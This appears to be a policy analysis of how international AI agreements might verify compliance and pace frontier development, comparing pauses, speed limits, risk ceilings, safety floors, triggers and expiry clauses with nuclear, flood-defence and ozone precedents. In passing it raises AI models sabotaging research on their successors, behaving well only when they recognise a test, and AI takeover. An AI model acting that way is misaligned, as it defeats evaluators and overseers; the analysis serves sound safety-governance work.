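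The early work therefore led to a quick negotiation and a network that makes secret testing much riskier, even without a treaty in force. But it couldn't make governments want the ban. The treaty organisation also can't use one of its strongest tools, sending inspectors to a suspicious site, until the treaty takes effect.

The case also suggests that uncertain political agreement limits what AI verification is worth. If verification already had an 80 percent chance of being ready and political agreement had only a 50 percent chance, f would still be 0.6. But perfect verification would lower f only to 0.5, and would be worth 1.0 instead of 4.0.

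AI is technically harder to monitor than nuclear testing in at least one way. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that other countries can record from their own territory, while a training run produces no comparable signal. Much of the equipment for checking AI would have to sit inside data centres in the monitored country, which would have to agree to it.

### Whether there is enough time

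Anthropic wants a way to verify a slowdown but worries about how long it would take to build. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) quotes the company's warning that earlier verification systems "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". Anthropic adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein thinks the company understates the difficulty, because it doesn't mention China.

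The nuclear record supports only part of this warning. Twenty years passed between the first meeting of the expert group and the test-ban treaty, but for most of that time governments were unwilling to negotiate a full ban. Once they wanted results, they could move quickly. The United States set up an agency for inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, one of Anthropic's examples, in January 1988, and inspections began that July. But those inspectors were counting missiles, which is easier than determining what a chip has computed.

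If a dangerous model is two or three years away, new chips won't be ready in time. Declarations, registers, inspections and some power and network monitoring could be ready, though they would support only fairly crude limits. It therefore makes sense to start with these methods while developing the slower ones in case the danger takes longer to arrive.

### Surveillance and established companies

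Equipment used to verify a treaty can also serve other purposes. Records of who uses computing power could expose customers' secrets, and chips that stop working without a licence would give the licence issuer power over other countries' economies. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown for this reason, and warns that large AI companies could use control over computing power to hold back smaller rivals and academic research.

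Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exclude nearly all private individuals and most research groups. They would also design the monitoring equipment to protect secrets and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. Better technology can reduce the conflict between privacy and verification, but Ansari doubts that it can remove the conflict.

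The conflict will probably get worse as dangerous models need less compute. To keep covering those models, inspectors would have to monitor smaller sites, and therefore more people. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would start monitoring at 16 H100 chips, which a university department might own. Small organisations would also find the fixed costs of compliance harder to bear than Google would. Governments could pay for the equipment, but they could avoid the wider intrusion only by accepting that some dangerous models will escape the limit.

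### Preparation in place of a decision

Building capacity may also become a substitute for using it. A minister can announce a testing centre or a pilot project without upsetting anyone, then point to it whenever someone asks for a limit. The expert group in Geneva worked for almost 18 years before formal talks on the treaty began, and governments that didn't want a ban could cite its meetings as progress.

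The bind-or-wait example shows how much this could add to the loss from waiting. So far it has assumed that governments always try to impose the rule once evidence arrives. Let u be the chance that they do. With f at 0.2, the loss from waiting is 21 − 8u, which is 13 if u is 1, as before, and 17 if u is 0.5. The loss would also be 17 with no verification programme and governments that always tried to act. A programme that cut u from 1 to 0.5 would therefore be worth nothing, even if all the equipment worked.

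Preparation could instead make action more likely by removing the excuse that nobody can check compliance with a limit. Governments can help by saying, when they fund verification work, what they expect it to make possible and when they will decide whether to use it.

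## Choose the form of limit

Governments that can check on one another still have to agree on what to limit. A treaty could cap AI capabilities, pause or slow their growth, or regulate the danger without limiting the pace. Each form leaves the parties with different choices once they know more.

| Form | What it does | Choice it keeps open | Choice it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | Sets the highest capability or training compute | Never building anything more dangerous | Going further if AI proves safe, since that takes an amendment |
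| Pause | Stops frontier development for a period | Stopping for longer or going further | Learning from more capable models |
| Speed limit | Caps how far AI may advance in each period | Stopping before the next step | Undoing the steps already taken |
| Risk ceiling | Caps the chance of catastrophe in each month | Moving quickly when that is safe | Finishing by a set date |
| Safety floor | Reserves a minimum share of compute for safety research | Going further with better protection | Stopping, because development continues |

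### A two-year example

Suppose a firm can run an AI system at small or large scale for two years, and can scale up but never back down. If the system is safe, society gains 2 a year at small scale and 3 at large scale. If it is dangerous, society loses 2 a year at small scale and 8 at large scale. The chance that it is dangerous is 20 percent, and everyone learns whether it is at the end of the first year. The firm bears only a quarter of any loss, so without a rule it starts at large scale.

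| Rule | If safe (0.8) | If dangerous (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | −16 | 1.6 |
| Permanent cap at small scale | 4 | −4 | 2.4 |
| One-year pause, then decide | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Speed limit: small scale for a year, then large if safe | 5 | −4 | 3.2 |

The speed limit does best here because society gets some benefit while it waits for the evidence, without committing to large scale. If a dangerous system did more than 4 of harm a year even at small scale, though, the best limit for the first year would be zero, which is a pause. If no evidence were coming, the best limit would never rise, which would make it a permanent cap. A regulator who can set any speed limit can therefore reproduce the other two rules whenever they are better.

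### Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this result. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and it can't reverse the scaling. The two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect of large-scale use may take years to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and accepts more risk, because it either escapes some of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains.

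An *adaptive speed limit* is a series of caps, ℓ̄₁ ≤ ℓ̄₂ ≤ … ≤ ℓ̄_T, one for each period. In period t the firm may choose any level up to ℓ̄_t at no charge, but none above it. The limit is adaptive because each cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then from the passage of time and the scale the technology has reached. The regulator finds the caps by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only its own information.

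This limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result of any rule in the model, including taxes (Theorem 1). The guarantee holds for every way the firm might privately learn and every degree of extra risk-taking that the model allows.

In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the regulator running the firm directly, which is worth 3.2 in the two-year example. The proof also shows that the limit never does worse than this when the firm has private information. The firm may use that information to go slower than the limit, but it accepts more risk than society does, so any information alarming enough to slow the firm would also have persuaded the regulator to slow down. In the example, the firm would put off small-scale use only if it thought danger was more than two-thirds likely, while society would want it to wait at anything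 above one-third. If the firm privately knew from the start whether the system was dangerous, it would never launch a dangerous one, and society would get 4.0.

By Theorem 2, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers this guarantee and is *time-consistent*. A time-consistent rule is one the regulator would stick to, because it could never later find a replacement that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

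Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the outset, provided they use the same caps and do not penalise a firm for reaching them. They may charge a firm more for staying below the cap than for reaching it. Unlike a plain speed limit, a rule with such charges rewards speed. Halfway through the scheme, the regulator would want to remove that reward, because some firms would then stop earlier and society would be safer. A firm could foresee the change and adjust its behaviour to influence the next rule.

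This matters for treaties because governments often can't bind their successors. But the model has one regulator and no rival state, so Theorem 2 does not show that two governments would keep to a shared limit. If a rival ran a dangerous system at large scale in the first year, the world would suffer the loss of 8 whatever limit applied at home. Two governments would also have different information, and the one that was ahead might want the cap to rise sooner.

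The regulator in the model also observes the technology's level perfectly and can block any breach. To calculate the caps, it has to know how likely danger is and how evidence will arrive, and governments know neither with much confidence. The guarantee also depends on the firm losing something when society does, since a firm that profited from a disaster would have no reason to hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

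### Four ways to pace American companies

A week after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, offered more concrete rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (5 August 2026) describes four options for the American government and suggests that they could also work internationally.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. This would take almost no preparation, but some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data for later and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

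Another option would require at least 70 percent of compute to go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for overt capability research. Inspectors can't easily tell safety research from capability research, but the publication requirement would discourage companies from using safety compute to improve their models, because they would pay for all of the work and share the results with competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety floor at about 5 percent and raise it once the details worked.

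Instead of the floors, the government could impose a lag, allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most if AI research was accelerating. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

The group prefers a ceiling on risk to the other options, provided a government could run it well. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. Fixed floors gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a ceiling slows companies when the danger is greatest. A ceiling also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, even inefficient ones.

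A risk of 1 percent a month is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules, for example, allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The ceiling is also the option most open to abuse, since companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The United States and China would also have to agree on the assessors, which the group expects to be harder than agreeing within one country.

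### Danger from time and danger from progress

Whether slowing down helps depends on where the danger comes from. Some danger accrues with time, because a model already in use might cause a catastrophe in any month. This is usually called "state risk". Other danger accrues with progress, because each more powerful model might behave in ways nobody expected. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the danger from progress "step risk". The philosopher Toby Ord calls it "transition risk".

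Suppose existing models carry a hazard of 0.005 a month, and the next advance adds 0.10 in total, however long it takes. The total hazard is 0.15 if the advance takes 10 months and 0.20 if it takes 20. The slower path is safer only if researchers use the extra time to cut the hazard of the advance by more than half. A pause, while it lasts, removes the hazard from progress, but people remain exposed to existing models.

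Li Gan combines these dangers with safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan's formula for the hazard in any month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, h is the danger of having that model in use, and k is the danger of each further unit of capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of danger. A hazard is a rate, so if it stays at 0.01 a month for a year, the total is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

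### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise its public that monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling, and promise its generals that the country won't lose its lead by falling more than a year behind schedule. Gan asks whether it can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

The scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. That period lasts 18 months at full speed and may last up to 30 with a year of permitted delay.

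Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each. To meet it, safety research must cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, or halve it 5.8 times. If the companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full cut takes about 17 months.

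Seventeen months fits within 30, but that estimate depends on an assumed productivity for safety research. If the research were half as productive, the reduction would take about 34 months and no rule could satisfy both promises. Both can hold only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 57 percent, of the assumed value. The true minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no compute for building the models.

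Gan therefore tests a plan that leaves room for development. The companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed, one year late. Compute quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the companies' compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Under this plan, the companies keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value.

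At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The plan reduces risk by more than this comparison suggests, because the 75 percent figure assumes the higher productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and they receive no services for the first 30 months. A government that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could use a milder plan with the same 8 percent risk, under which customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years.

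Five of the main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements:

- the 18 months at full speed;
- the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed;
- the reduction of that chance to about 40 percent under a system of outside risk assessors;
- the three leading companies;
- the year of delay that the United States could afford before China caught up.

Gan derives the productivity of safety research indirectly from the same judgments. The calculation treats the system of assessors as a 12-month pause and works out how productive research would have to be in that time to bring 75 percent down to 40. A month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan chose other inputs, such as compute doubling every six months, for illustration.

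Many experts would consider the 75 percent too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent, and a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. In Gan's tests, the 57 and 69 percent thresholds stay the same at lower figures, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the final hazard were a tenth as large and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the necessary research would take about 7 months, and the conflict would be much milder.

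The ceiling also limits the total danger less than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plans carry far less risk because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. A treaty could instead cap the total hazard over the whole period, which would limit the probability directly.

### If safety research disappoints

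If safety research turns out to be less productive than assumed, a ceiling makes companies wait longer, while under floors, pauses and lags the dates stay the same and the danger grows. In Gan's scenario, one version of the ceiling delays companies by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A government may prefer fixed dates if it fears its rival more than the technology, and a ceiling if it fears the technology more.

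If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development would only expose people to dangerous models for longer. A combination of floors like the one the AI Futures Project suggests would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag would raise it by 16.8 points. A safety floor that takes compute only from customers would not change the dates or the danger, so people would lose only the services that compute would have provided.

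Even then, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability by 4.7 points. Compute would keep growing during the pause, so companies would afterwards pass more quickly through the levels where merely having the model is dangerous. This result assumes that advancing twice as fast creates only twice the monthly danger. If hurried development were disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could make things worse.

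Gan also compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Safety floors lower the probability of catastrophe in every case, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. An early pause that redirects compute to safety also lowers it in every case, by between 21 and 68 points. The ceiling's effect varies most, from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24. Because floors help under all ten assumptions, there is reason to include one even in a treaty that relies mainly on another kind of rule.

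### When a pause is worth most

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to start a year's pause devoted to safety is at the beginning, with the Automated Coder. Starting then cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15, because the knowledge gained makes every later model safer and the current model is still fairly safe. Waiting helps only if more capable models make safety research more productive and older knowledge also becomes less useful. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best starting point moves to month 9.2. A pause starting then lowers the probability by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 if it starts immediately.

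Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts more weight on waiting for better models to study. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, they can examine it directly and use it to help with safety work, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". He assumes very fast safety progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. For many settings, he finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing such a system quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years.

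The model weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the deaths that it might prevent. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400. In the simplest version, which doesn't discount the future, the best waiting time is

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. With p₀ at 50 percent, the formula gives:

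| Yearly cut in the danger | Best wait | Danger at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waits are longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, the necessary research is soon done.

These results are based only on the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays to avoid extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the narrower view as correct, and the paper says that it implies no particular policy. A government should decide whether it agrees with counting only people alive now before it treats the 50 percent risk in the table's first row as acceptable.

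Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse another when they need one. Exempting national security could push research into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap ahead when it ends. A pause meant to be brief could also become permanent. Bostrom thinks a leading company that used its lead to pause would avoid many of these problems, because the pause would end once a competitor caught up. Two countries that are level could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

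Governments that save a pause for the last moment must be able to recognise that moment and act on it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start now, but they warn that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might agree that the milestone had arrived only after more dangerous ones had passed. They all support trying moderate limits immediately, so that officials learn how to run stricter ones.

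### An open-ended pause or a managed pace

The same group had already proposed an international agreement, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a pause followed by something like a speed limit. The two countries declare their compute and temporarily stop new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. After long negotiations, they let training resume under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. One aim, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to prohibit sudden leaps from automated AI research and keep progress close to its historical pace.

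The main alternative is to stay stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until developers had adequate protections, which could take decades. Such a pause has no fixed end but isn't meant to be permanent. It would also be easier to check. *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that inspectors could enforce a ban on compute-intensive AI research through declarations and physical visits, without countries needing digital access to each other's data centres.

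The AI Futures Project fears that even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade, perhaps during a worse international crisis, and that secret projects would have more time to succeed. It concedes that a halt would be the better choice if the agreement were stable and building more capable models early on did little for safety. Gan's scenario gives some support to stopping early, because its first year of safety research doesn't require better models. But in that scenario, a year's pause reduces the danger of later models by almost two-thirds if safety research continues with the usual effort, and not at all if it makes no progress.

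Someone has to decide when Plan A's speed limit should rise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan details how each government could monitor and even destroy the other's compute, but contains no real procedure for making decisions. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a single regulator raises the cap as it learns. Under a treaty, each increase could become a new negotiation, and a party that benefited from the current cap could block it.

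## Write triggers, review dates and expiry into the agreement

A treaty that must be renegotiated every time the evidence changes will usually lag behind the evidence. Governments can instead agree on some changes in advance. They choose *signposts*, which are indicators to watch, and set *triggers*, which are signpost values at which a stated obligation begins, tightens or ends. A review date commits them to look at the evidence again, and an expiry date ends the rule unless they renew it.

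### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

Water engineers have a well-developed method for writing such plans, because they build defences that must last a century without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out ten steps and illustrates them with the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water.

Planners first define success in measurable terms. For the lake, this meant a century with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages at most about once in ten years. They then look for futures in which the current policy would fail, and list actions that might help.

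Next, they work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting the objectives (its *adaptation tipping point*) and estimate when those conditions will arrive (its *sell-by date*). The current water policy had a sell-by date about 30 years away, and modest improvements would add about 10 years. A rough estimate is enough, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

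Planners then link the actions into pathways, in which a new action starts when the previous one stops working. They choose a few preferred pathways and decide which signposts to watch and which triggers would start the next action. The finished plan lists what to do now, what can wait, and what the government must do now to keep a later action possible. For example, the Dutch government would not need to raise the lake's level much before 2080, but it could restrict building around the lake now so that raising it later remains possible. In the last two steps, the government carries out the first actions and monitors the signposts.

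The sell-by date depends heavily on the objective. Newer modelling suggested that the current policy would last about 50 years if a shortage once in ten years were acceptable, and that the earlier dates matched a much stricter standard of one shortage in 100 years. If a treaty promises "safe AI" without saying how much risk is acceptable, nobody can calculate when its rules will stop working. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose.

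An AI treaty could use the same method. The entries below are illustrations.

| Rule | Stops working when | Signpost | Next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | A dangerous model needs less compute than the cap | Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Lower cap |
| Satellite searches for data centres | Dangerous training fits into a small site | Power needed for that training | Register of chips |
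| Safety tests before release | Models behave well only when they recognise a test | Difference between behaviour in tests and in use | Pause on more capable models |

### Setting a trigger early enough

Few actions take effect on the day someone orders them. A trigger must therefore fire earlier than the danger by at least the time needed to notice, decide and act:

latest trigger date = earliest plausible date of danger − lead time

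Suppose governments fear a model that can carry out hacking operations that would take a human expert 64 hours. They test models every three months, so a model that reaches the trigger value just after one round could go unnoticed for three months. Confirming the result takes another month, and consulting the other parties takes two. Companies and inspectors then need six months to put safeguards in place and check them. The lead time is 3 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 12 months. If the dangerous model will probably arrive in month 30 but could arrive in month 24, the trigger value must be low enough that a model reaches it by month 12.

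The treaty also has to say what the signpost will read at that point. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be

64 × 2^(−12/d) hours.

AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months gives a trigger of about 23 hours, and its revised estimate of 4.7 months gives about 11 hours. If governments had written the 23-hour trigger into a treaty, they would have had about 7 months' warning, and their safeguards would have arrived 5 months late.

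Drafters could fix the lead time instead of the number of hours. The obligation would begin when the fastest credible forecast put the danger within 12 months, and technical staff would recalculate the trigger after each round of tests. This would adjust to faster progress but give the forecasters a lot of power, so the treaty would have to specify who they are and what methods they may use.

Some signposts give no warning. On AISI's Zero Energy range, success jumped from zero to 100 percent between generations of OpenAI models, so a trigger set at 20 percent would have fired no earlier than one set at 100 percent. Counting completed steps, or testing models on easier networks, would be more likely to show progress before the final success.

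Measurements can also vary too much to be useful. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows differ so much from year to year that they are a poor sign of climate change, whereas sea level and land use change gradually. Serious AI accidents are similarly irregular, and they are rare, so the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score is probably a better signpost.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

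London's flood defences are a long-running test of this approach. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan covers the walls along the river and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes to keep storm tides out of the city.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) describes the plan's ten indicators of change, which the agency uses to decide whether to act earlier or later than planned. They include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

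Thames Barrier closures show how an indicator can lead to a decision. The barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because engineers need time between closures to maintain it, according to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. Because the limit is an average, one unusual winter doesn't set off an expensive response. Carbon Brief reported that by 18 February 2014 the gates had closed 43 times in the 2013/14 season, 38 of them because of river flooding. They had closed only 35 times in the whole of the 1990s.

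Brand and Haigh's team simulated many possible futures to estimate when closures would become too frequent. Partly as a result, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also brought forward, from 2050 to 2040, the deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The chosen option has to be working by 2070, so the new deadline leaves 30 years for planning and construction instead of 20. For the defences downstream, the agency raised its estimate of planning time alone from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

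Even the new dates may be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials told ministers in August 2026 that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than expected. The IET, an engineering institution, says a replacement is expected to cost at least £20 billion. The government should choose one between 2020 and 2030 if it takes 30 years to complete, or between 2030 and 2040 if it takes 20. A decision in 2040 would be on time only if the replacement took no more than 20 years and the current barrier lasted until 2060.

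The plan's monitoring has worked, in that the agency noticed the change and moved its deadlines decades before the barrier was likely to fail. But its first estimates of the danger and the lead time were too optimistic, and no government has yet had to commit the £20 billion. An AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times between reviews held five years apart.

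### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Environment Agency can change its own plan, but states normally need each other's consent to change a treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a procedure that makes some changes much easier.

The parties must reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. They can then *adjust* the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's list. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment needs no ratification and normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

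The procedure let the parties tighten the limits quickly as the science improved. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped them pay. By contrast, the carbon dioxide amendment to the London Protocol had, after 16 years, still not received most of the acceptances it needed.

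The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to being outvoted, and it could leave on a year's notice. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, which made tighter limits cheaper, and a more capable AI model may have no such substitute.

An AI treaty could still borrow the structure. The main text would contain the purpose, inspections and voting rules, and an annex would contain the compute cap, approved tests and trigger values. The parties could then lower the cap without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

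The voting rule would be harder to copy. Before 1990, a majority under the Montreal Protocol also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty counted computing power the same way, the United States, which has most of it, could block any change, while China could not. A rule that required both to agree would give each a veto. The treaty could weaken these vetoes by letting the trigger tighten the limit automatically unless both countries vote to stop it. But a government that wouldn't accept being outvoted might not accept an automatic rule either.

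### Fixed terms and renegotiation

States can also keep a treaty flexible by signing it for a fixed term and renegotiating when the term ends. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models when they should do this. In the model, two states expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains. They learn this from experience under the agreement, and they can choose either a permanent agreement or a fixed-term one followed by a permanent one.

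In the model, greater uncertainty about who will gain makes a fixed term more attractive, because risk-averse states want a chance to correct an uneven division of the gains. *Noise*, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause, makes a fixed term less attractive, because states learn less from experience.

A simplified version shows how the two work against each other. Let σ² be the variance of the agreement's effect on a state and n² the variance of the noise, and assume that both follow bell curves. Suppose each unit of variance costs a state 0.1. After one period of experience, renegotiation is worth

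0.1 × σ² × σ²/(σ² + n²).

Suppose renegotiating costs each state 0.5. If σ² is 9 and there is no noise, renegotiation is worth 0.9, so the states should choose a fixed term. If n² is also 9, renegotiation is worth only 0.45, and they should sign permanently. If σ² then rises to 18, renegotiation is worth 1.2, and a fixed term is better again.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested related predictions on a random sample of international agreements and found strong support for them. States were more likely to choose fixed terms when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk.

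The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main case in the 2001 article. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the American and Soviet drafts set no end date, but America's European allies insisted on a 25-year term because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. Koremenos recounts that their fear that the treaty would obstruct European integration proved groundless. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

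The extension required a decision by a majority of the parties, so no single state could end the treaty by refusing. As the deadline approached, some developing countries claimed that the treaty would expire. Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*. The deadline gave states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power, which they used to obtain new promises on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East.

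Koremenos's model fits AI imperfectly. It has states renegotiating because they have learned something, with their bargaining power unchanged. In AI, a country could pull far ahead during a three-year agreement and demand much better terms for renewal. Koremenos also assumes that states resolve their uncertainty once, but each generation of AI systems may bring new uncertainty, which is a reason to hold repeated reviews rather than a single renegotiation.

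Noise is also a reason not to make the term too short. With σ² and n² both at 9, one year's results resolve half the uncertainty, and four years' results resolve 80 percent if the noise is independent from year to year. But four years is a long time to keep a bad AI rule. The parties to a treaty could hold technical reviews of its triggers often and renegotiate the division of benefits less often.

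### What an expiry clause is worth

In the bind-or-wait example, suppose an expiry clause cut r, the chance that governments cannot withdraw a mistaken rule, from 0.8 to 0.2. The loss from binding would be

0.8 × [4 + 20(1 − 0.5 × 0.8)] = 12.8.

This is 4.8 less than before, and well below the 17.0 from waiting.

The calculation assumes that the rule continues if no decisive evidence arrives. If it lapses instead, the expected loss from dangerous AI rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, while the expected loss from needless rules falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8, so the loss from binding rises by 2, to 14.8. If renewal also fails 60 percent of the time when evidence does show danger, the same failure rate as for an attempt to impose a new rule, the loss rises by another 6.

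| How the rule ends | Loss from binding |
|---|---|
| No expiry clause | 17.6 |
| It continues unless evidence shows that it is needless | 12.8 |
| It lapses unless evidence shows that it is needed | 14.8 |
| The same, but renewal fails 60 percent of the time | 20.8 |

If one state can block renewal, an expiry clause can therefore be worse than either a permanent rule or waiting. A safer clause would require a review on a fixed date and keep the rule in force until a majority decided to end it. The rule would then be harder to withdraw than one that expired automatically, so r might not fall all the way to 0.2.

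Expiry also weakens a rule while it is in force. A company that expects the limit to end in three years has less reason to invest in complying and more reason to stall. It can also prepare a large training run to start on the day the limit ends. Monitoring equipment that costs 30 works out at 10 a year if the limit lasts three years, compared with 3 a year if it lasts ten. In the example, an expiry clause that raised the chance of the rule failing by about 23 percentage points would cancel the gain of 4.8.

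### If-then commitments and shared warning signs

AI companies have used triggers since 2023, mostly in voluntary policies. Holden Karnofsky popularised the term *if-then commitment* in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model gains a given dangerous ability, its developer must either have stated safeguards in place or delay the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it below them.

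A *conditional pause* applies the same idea to several developers at once. Alaga and Schuett describe a five-step scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. Once notified, the other developers pause their own similar work. The developers then investigate, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual, run by a shared auditor or required by law.

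Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the hardest parts to define. It has to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. They don't propose a value. In a survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Fewer would probably have agreed if the question had included a number.

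Supporters argue that a conditional pause is easier to agree on than an immediate one, because nobody has to give up current work, and that it lets researchers study more capable models before stopping. Both advantages depend on having the arrangements for a pause in place before the trigger is met, because governments that start negotiating only then have in effect followed a policy of waiting.

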